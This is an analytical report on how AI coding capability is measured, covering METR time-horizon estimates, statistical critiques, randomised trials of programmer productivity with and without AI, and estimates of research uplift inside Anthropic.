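Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, calls 50% success a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his response to the alarm over METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks the main problem with generative AI is its unreliability, and that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address it.

The philosopher Toby Ord had already proposed a simple way to work out how much shorter the horizon gets when the bar is higher. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so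 success declines like a radioactive substance with a fixed half-life:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The 99% horizon would be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, a gap of just over six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about three and a half years after they reached 50%. The lag would be just under two years if horizons double every 3.6 months.

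*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's measurements on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, which readers can use to check Ord's ratio.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, by Ord's ratio | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 19 min | 12 min |
| GPT-5 | 203 min | 65 min | 38 min |
| Opus 4.5 | 293 min | 94 min | 49 min |
| Opus 4.6 | 719 min | 231 min | 70 min |

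In every case, the measured 80% horizon is shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. For Opus 4.6, it is about 0.10 times the 50% horizon, instead of 0.32 times. The model fails at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would suggest, given how well it does on long ones.

One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour has understood the problem. Ord came to accept this explanation in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that allowed the risk to change. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that the risk declined for every model. It declined even faster for humans, so a human would succeed more often on very long tasks than an AI with the same 50% horizon.

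Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which Ord mentioned in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent's 50% horizon across all tasks is then 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. This ratio is less than half of Ord's, even though the risk of failure stays constant within each task.

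Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve alone cannot separate these explanations. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish them. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, an agent should be exactly as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a two-hour task as in one attempt at a four-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. If the risk falls during a task, two successes at the two-hour task should be less likely than one success at the four-hour task.

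In METR's older data, two successes were more common for all five leading models. Taken at face value, this suggests that the risk may rise during a task, and counts against both a falling risk and the constant risk Ord originally proposed. But the test relies on assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data, and on the newer task set the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The agreement between attempts could also mean that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

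An AI's repeated attempts at the same task tend to all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of sets of repeated attempts, while METR's fitted curves would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. A 50% horizon therefore mostly means that an AI can do about half the tasks of that length, rather than that it has an even chance at each. This weakens Marcus's objection where people can learn which jobs to hand over or can easily check the result. The objection still applies when someone needs a new kind of job done right the first time and can't tell whether it was.

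Requiring a higher success rate does not appear to slow the trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of its original paper, found that the horizon doubled every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%. Marcus was right that the chart had plenty of room left at 80%, but between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the horizon grew faster there than at 50%. The 80% horizon rose from 70 minutes to three hours and six minutes, a factor of 2.7, while the estimated 50% horizon rose by a factor of about 1.5.

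The 80% figures also have problems. METR originally estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Moss calculated that for randomly chosen tasks the figure is less than a minute, because very hard tasks pull the average down. METR's staff replied that their curve already includes the hard tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, which gave recent leading AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The data barely constrain the 99% horizon. Ord notes that two curves that fit about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

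### How closely the tasks resemble real work

The broadest criticism of METR's chart is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which begins with limitations that METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work. No task involves other people or agents, few require the AI to economise on a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The environment also doesn't change on its own while the AI works. METR had rated its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

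The 30% figure is out of date, since the best model in that study had a horizon of about an hour, but newer evidence suggests the same weakness. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Models were still weaker at judgement than at coding in the November tests described by Newsroom America, and the company records that Naam cites also suggest this.

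METR largely accepts the point about realism. Thomas Kwa explains in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that the problem is hard to fix because any task that a program can mark can also be used to train a model, and AI companies train on huge numbers of such tasks. To avoid overstating what AI can do in real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to sort out.

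Witkin's other main criticism is of the human completion times. In the study behind most of METR's longer tasks, 140 engineers made 563 attempts. METR's original chart used 286 successful attempts on 97 of those tasks, or about three per task. METR found the engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour. Witkin considers the sample far too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general, and points out that people paid by the hour earn more by working slowly. If the engineers did work slowly, the tasks would look longer and the AI would look more capable.

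The pay was less perverse than that, because testers also earned bonuses for success and speed, including one for the fastest time. Still, METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. Its testers start each task without that knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's testers.

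Like other errors in the human times, these would change the doubling time only if they varied with task length. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of three, forecast dates would move back by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the fast rate and 11 months at the slow one. That delay matters to someone expecting an automated coder in 2027, but the growth rate would be the same.

Kwa argues that even an error that grew with task length would hardly change the long-run doubling time, because METR's longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest. His colleague Tom Cunningham points out that the times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates, so a consistent error in them could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. Such an error would affect forecasts based on the faster recent trend more than those based on the trend since 2019.

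Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. Most of METR's longer problems came from a set in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions, which probably ended up in training data. Barry tested part of this by removing the 34 tasks that METR had made public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, which suggests that memorised answers don't explain the trend.

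Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a drop of 40%. Almost all of the drop came from a few research problems in which the AI has to optimise something, such as making a program run faster. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation in other tests too. But Barry's check still includes any task whose solution someone else has put online, so it addresses only part of Witkin's objection.

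Marcus is right that the chart covers only software, and METR agrees. Kwa reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

### Work that is easy to check

METR's tasks can also understate what AI can do. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite for software tasks that are very easy to check and need few new ideas. He had previously expected a factor of about four. But he estimates that horizons on a random selection of tasks from inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

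Applied to Opus 4.6, the best public model when Greenblatt revised his views in early 2026, these factors give three different horizons at the same 50% success rate:

| Kind of work | Approximate 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Software tasks that are very easy to check | 240 hours, or six work weeks |
| METR's suite | 12 hours |
| Tasks inside AI companies | 4 to 6 hours |

A program can score METR's tasks too, but the AI often can't score its own work while doing them. Greenblatt thinks this explains most of the difference. When an agent can write a good set of tests, it can keep running them and fixing whatever fails until the compute budget runs out. A bad early decision does little harm because a later test will expose it. Easy checking also helps during training, because the AI company can reward the model for passing tests.

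Greenblatt tried this on two large software projects that he thought would take people three to 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the agents did what he judged to be three to 12 months of useful work on each. The code was poor, and he sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going. On an AI research problem that was also easy to check but had already been heavily optimised, they made a few days to a little over a week of progress. They were bad at finding promising ideas, so they mostly made small adjustments.

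These are one researcher's judgements about a handful of unnamed projects. The factor of 20 is a rough guess, and he considers a factor of more than 100 plausible. It also applies only at a 50% success rate. At 90%, he expects a horizon of hours or days even on this kind of work.

The choice of horizon can change a forecast more than any of the statistical corrections. The longest horizon in the table is about 50 times the one for company tasks. That is a gap of 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months to close at the fast rate and more than three years at the slow one. The shorter horizon is more relevant to when AI could do all the coding at an AI company. Greenblatt says that little AI research is both easy and cheap to check, because it often requires expensive experiments or judgement to interpret the results. Building a well-specified internal tool comes close to meeting both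 conditions, so he expects AI to speed up such work a great deal and research as a whole by much less.

### Converting an index score into hours

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published the model's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR did not publish a time-horizon measurement until May, so forecasters who wanted one sooner had to convert the index score into hours. This common shortcut could then be checked against METR's measurement.

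*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Anthropic's estimate that its models were now improving 4.28 times as fast as before, if the change of pace came with Opus 4.6. The time horizon had been doubling about every three months, so at the new pace it would double every 0.7 months. In the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview there would have been 2.86 doublings, and

$$12 \text{ hours} \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87 \text{ hours}$$

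Anthropic had also published a second estimate, in which the pace rose by a factor of only 1.86, starting with Opus 4.5. The same calculation with that factor gives 28 hours. Using the article's figure from the graph, an eight-point gain that used to take about six months, gives roughly 50 hours. So the answer could be 28, 50 or 87 hours, before allowing for error in the 12-hour starting point.

Donahue used a more careful method and got a much lower figure. He took the 14 models released since o1 that had both an index score and a METR measurement, and fitted a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon. For Mythos Preview, the line gave 16.4 hours at 50% success and 2.7 hours at 80%. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since his line puts Opus 4.6 at about nine hours instead of 12. His result also depended on which models and curves he used. With all 19 models,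 different curves gave estimates from 7.7 to 27.1 hours.

In its own March test of an early version of Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder. The 87-hour figure is above that interval, but the interval's upper limit is not very reliable because METR had so few tasks of this length.

The 80% horizon is a better test, because METR has many more tasks of around three hours. Applying 2.86 doublings to Opus 4.6's 70 minutes gives a prediction of 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview. The slower of Anthropic's two estimates gives 2.8 hours and Donahue's line gives 2.7, both close to the measured 3.1. So the conversion to 87 hours was probably far too high for METR's kind of task.

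Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour mark on two of three demanding research tasks in Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.6 had not reached that mark on either of the two. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and the other was to reduce the error of a forecasting model. Both have a single number that the AI can keep trying to improve, and Greenblatt would expect a horizon many times longer than METR's on tasks like that.

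## Experiments that time programmers with and without AI

Benchmarks test an AI working alone on a prepared task. A programmer who uses AI at work has to explain the job, wait for an answer, read the code and fix it. A model can score well on a benchmark and still save the programmer no time, so some researchers measure the saving directly by timing programmers with and without AI.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which programmers get AI, or which tasks they may use it for, so a large difference in time probably comes from the AI. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead, because keen users may be faster programmers anyway, or may use AI only for easy tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of coding agents, points out that randomised trials can establish causes but that some of their tasks don't much resemble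 real work. In 2025 METR ran a trial on real work.

### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

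Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything likely to take more than two hours, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds. Because METR randomised tasks rather than people, the same programmers worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between them mattered less.

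It also helped that the programmers wrote the list before the coin flip. Some other trials count lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, by writing wordier code or leading people to split a job into smaller pieces.

When the coin flip allowed AI, the programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and logged their hours, including time spent on corrections that reviewers asked for. METR then estimated *S*, the proportional change in time, which also gives the uplift:

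$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1, \qquad \text{uplift} = \frac{1}{1+S}$$

The programmers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84x, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. METR corrected for this using predictions the programmers had made beforehand.

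### What the programmers believed

Almost everyone had expected the opposite. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result, and offered to pay them for accurate predictions.

| | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61x |
| Programmers' prediction | −24% | 1.32x |
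| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The programmers' estimate after the study is the most troubling for forecasters, because they had by then done dozens of hours of work with and without AI and were still wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlation with actual times was about 0.6), so their error was specific to AI's effect. Someone who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took, but has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI.

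METR does not know why the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed so badly. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully address the question. The screen recordings may help explain the error. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reading the AI's output and sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

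The same error probably made the slowdown worse. Nobody had to use AI, so programmers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, and the experiment should then have measured little or no slowdown.

Employees surveyed at AI companies also have to guess how much AI speeds them up, so they could report a 1.25x speedup even if AI slowed them down. Better questions may help. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, because AI can save hours on work of little value.

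### Why AI slowed these programmers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the programmers' excessive optimism, their long experience with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information that the maintainers knew but had never written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. All of them reported having to modify AI-written code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

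AI helped the programmers more on unfamiliar tasks. One programmer who had never used Git hooks, small scripts that run when someone saves a change, thought AI had saved him three hours. AI slowed programmers down more on tasks where they rated themselves close to expert. METR treats this result as suggestive, since 246 tasks are too few to divide into many groups.

The 44% of programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount to the rest, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This suggests that inexperience with the tools doesn't explain the slowdown, though someone with hundreds of hours of practice might get different results.

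The programmers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour of work, which could mean extra features or just wordier code. However, the people who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed down less than the others. If the extra work explained the slowdown, they should have been slowed down more.

The slowdown occurred even though the best models at the time solved well over half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of the trial's projects, but tended to leave out documentation and tests or break the project's style rules. Many such solutions would pass a benchmark that only runs a set of tests, but maintainers would not accept them until someone did the remaining work. METR later found the same problem on SWE-bench Verified, reporting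 in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' solutions that passed the tests.

The time horizon would have been a better guide. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at about an hour, while the trial's tasks took an average of two hours for people who knew the code very well. Newcomers, whose speed is closer to what METR's horizon describes, would have taken even longer. The horizon therefore implied that the AI would fail at most of these tasks when working alone.

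### Trials that found a speed-up

Several earlier trials, the main ones of which Becker and colleagues compare, had found that AI made programmers faster, although most tested weaker AI. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time. In 2024 Elise Paradis and colleagues found that AI cut the time programmers at a company spent on a set task by 21%.

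Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work on a much larger scale, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with AI completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior ones who knew their code showed little or none. The effect also varied by employer. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Copilot increased weekly code submissions by 13% to 22% at Microsoft, but by only 8% to 9% at Accenture.

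| Trial | Work | Programmers | AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | One small program from scratch | New to the code | Copilot | 2.3x |
| Paradis | A set task | New to the code | Not reported | 1.3x |
| Cui | Ordinary company work | Junior and senior | Copilot | 1.26x (tasks completed) |
| METR, 2025 | Own large projects | Five years on the project | Cursor, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | 0.84x |

The AI in Peng's trial was older than METR's, so better tools can't explain Peng's larger speed-up. The task and the programmers' experience are more likely reasons. Peng's participants wrote a web server from scratch, so none of them knew the code beforehand, and the AI's training data probably included many similar servers. They could also see the tests that their program had to pass, so they could check the AI's work at once. METR's participants, unlike the AI, already knew where to look in a million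 lines of code.

Cui's result is harder to compare with the others because it counts finished tasks, and that number can rise if people submit smaller tasks. Differences in measurement often make these studies hard to compare. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures related to productivity, with a typical study using five. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only 14 productivity studies that it could combine, half of them in laboratory settings. An average over such different trials would depend mostly on how many of them used small, self-contained tasks.

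METR's participants are probably the better comparison for forecasts about AI companies, whose engineers are also experienced and know their own code. But those engineers use AI far more than METR's participants did, and much of their code is newer.

### The follow-up, and the people who refused

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had taken part in the original trial, an uplift of about 1.2x, and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits, or 1.04x. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, since the 95% intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

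METR thinks these estimates are too low. By late 2025 many programmers would no longer agree to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some people also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of his AI-free tasks.

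Random assignment can't correct for which tasks programmers choose to submit, because it only makes the comparison fair among the submitted tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and the other five to nine. Over all ten, the time falls from 100 hours to 55, an uplift of 1.8x. If the programmer submits only the five tasks on which AI helps little, the trial will measure an uplift of 1.1x (50 hours against 45).

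Now suppose the AI improves until it can do eight of the ten tasks in two hours each, which raises the true uplift to 2.9x. If the programmer keeps all eight out of the trial, it compares 20 hours with 18 and still finds 1.1x. Better tools give people more reason to keep their best uses of AI out of the experiment, so the measured uplift can stay at 1.1x even as the true uplift grows.

The bias in METR's trial was smaller than in this example, because most people and most tasks were unaffected. Part of the bias arose because METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made giving up AI less attractive.

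*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole trial and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that programmers could partly predict where AI would help, so the tasks they held back probably had above-average savings. But 12% is still modest, and the true uplift could approach 2x only if the missing tasks were very different from the submitted tasks that programmers had expected to go well.

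Agents also made it hard to measure time spent on each task. Many programmers started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, and then couldn't say how long either task had taken. If they logged the waiting time, the trial would have missed much of the benefit of working on two things at once.

METR now calls this kind of trial unreliable, though it believes the newer tools did speed programmers up. If METR randomly assigned each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, nobody could hold back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part. METR could also run a shorter experiment with higher pay, or give everyone the same task, though it wouldn't be their real work.

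### Trials date quickly

The 19% slowdown is evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was an old model by late 2026. METR published its follow-up in February 2026, but that was soon out of date too, because Opus 4.6 came out the same month with a time horizon about 12 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. No published trial appears to have timed programmers with and without the models of late 2026.

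The closest experiment is a pilot in which every participant had AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months later. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

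Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task is also unusually easy to check, so the gap between the two models may be smaller in ordinary programming.

From 12 June to 1 July 2026, a US export-control directive cut off all customers from Fable 5, creating an unplanned test of how the model affected ordinary programming. The best model still available, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared Fable 5's users with developers who had never used it, before, during and after the suspension. The study measured the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted, and found that the higher benchmark score did not translate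 into more finished work.

This was not a randomised trial, and it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. People may also have postponed their hardest jobs until Fable 5 came back. And the share of changes accepted can stay the same even if each change takes less time to write, which is the saving METR's trials were designed to measure.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies as they adopted AI and found that coding agents raised coding productivity more than they raised the output of finished software. Code reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

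## What records from inside AI companies show

AI companies can observe their own staff using models that outside experimenters can't get. Their records therefore cover the newest AI and the workplace that matters most for forecasts of an automated coder. But the records lack a comparison group, since hardly anyone at these companies still works without AI. The companies also decide which records to publish.

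### Code output and staff surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic counts the lines of code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of only suggesting it. Kwa puts output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

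Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude wrote more than 800 fixes that made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were probably worth having, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job.

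Staff estimates of their own uplift from AI have risen even faster than the figures for code. An early post reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users, though wunan, who quotes the post in *wunan's shortform*, doubts it. Later figures come from Anthropic and from press accounts of METR's work there.

| AI model | Who answered | Uplift they reported |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Claude model | Heavy users | 2x (median) |
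| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | 4x (median) |
| Mythos 5, mid-2026 | Anthropic staff | about 6x |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff in informal polls | about 12x |

The March question asked people to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. Despite this fairly careful wording, Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4x. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project weighed a similar survey result against METR's trials and other evidence, and estimated an uplift of about 2x for coding alone.

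The October polls were much more casual. Employees answered them in the company's Slack chat, and Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's 2025 trial gave it another reason to distrust such answers, since programmers in the trial reported that AI sped them up when it was slowing them down.

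A 12x uplift is also hard to reconcile with how researchers spend their time. If someone used to code for half the day and AI made coding instantaneous, they would still have to do everything else six times faster to reach 12x. More likely, people were thinking of the tasks AI helps with most, or counting work they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends correcting survey answers for such low-value extra work, and describes the disagreement over the size of the uplift as one that better data could settle.

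### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate uplift from the code itself. His measure is the factor by which every researcher would have to speed up, in all their activities, to match the benefit of having AI. His simplest calculation makes five assumptions:

- A line of code does as much, and is worth as much, as a line written before 2025.
- Researchers used to spend half their time coding. This was roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked.
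- AI doesn't speed up the other half of their work at all.
- Researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.
- Code and other work combine according to the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics.

If code output rises by a factor *M*, and coding used to take up a share *β* of the time, the formula gives

$$\text{uplift} = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

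Each doubling of code multiplies research output by about 1.41, so an eightfold increase multiplies it by about 2.8. Amdahl's law would give only 1.8x for coding that is eight times faster, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In Kwa's calculation, researchers use code for more of their work as coding gets faster, for example by writing a quick program to test an idea they would once have argued about.

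The assumption about how code and other work combine seems the most arbitrary, so Kwa also tried a more general formula. It adds a number σ for how easily researchers can replace other work with code. When σ is low, extra code is nearly useless without more of everything else, as a left shoe is without a right one. When σ is high, code can stand in for much of the rest. If *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, then

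$$\text{uplift} = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{\text{uplift}^{\,\sigma-1}}$$

Nobody outside Anthropic has measured *g* or σ, but the second equation links them to the eightfold rise in code, so for each value of σ, only one coding speed-up is consistent with that rise.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
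|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes. In the second row, code is of limited use by itself, so researchers have moved most of their time to other work and could produce eight times the code only if AI made coding extremely fast. In the fourth row, researchers have shifted time toward coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa rules out the first row because he doesn't believe that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding. The other rows agree closely partly by luck, because σ has almost no effect when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

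The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share is 30% instead of half, the basic formula gives 1.9x. One-third gives exactly 2x, and 70% gives 4.3x. Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis would vary this share, which Anthropic could presumably estimate from its own records.

The most serious objection is that the extra code may be less valuable, because AI may speed up throwaway scripts far more than the code that runs a large training job. When Kwa gave important code a much smaller speed-up in another version of his model, the uplift fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

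AI may also write wordier code than people do. Ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial finished tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing by that reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold, and lowers his uplift estimate to between 1.8x and 2.1x. He doubts the correction should be that large, because Anthropic's output per person more than tripled after AI was already writing most of the code. Wordiness could explain that only if newer Claude models were much wordier than older ones, and he doesn't think they are.

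Some of the code may do new things of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents work and a program that redid a project's entire statistical method just to check one result. His model assumes that people stop writing such code when their time would be better spent elsewhere, but they may keep writing it because it is fun. Nate Rush of METR suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6x.

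Much of Anthropic's new code also goes into products such as Claude Code, which may bring in customers without making the next model better. However, Kwa's basic estimate counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x. That seems a reasonable guess, but with Rush's corrections, or if researchers spend less of their time coding than Kwa assumes, the code count is compatible with a speedup of less than 2x.

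To convert uplift into a speed-up of research as a whole, Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that also counts computing power:

$$\text{research speed-up} = (\text{uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in compute})^{0.45}$$

With compute held fixed, a 2.83x uplift speeds up research by 1.8x, and doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of about 3.5x. So Kwa's estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress.

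Greenblatt's rule also suggests that OpenAI's staff value their agents much less than Anthropic's polls imply. OpenAI asked research staff what share of their team's computing power they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. By that rule, losing 30% of its computing power would slow a team by about 15%. Someone who believed that agents had doubled the team's research speed should have been willing to give up nearly 80%. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may be especially reluctant to lose chips mid-project. Still, it yielded a far smaller estimate of the agents' value than asking staff how much faster they felt.

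### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the most detailed outside examination of the question so far. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

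METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and estimates of how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used that compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also lists code counts, spending on agents, and surveys by team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

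The main published measurement, by METR, compares how fast scores on Anthropic's benchmark index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training three of these since July.

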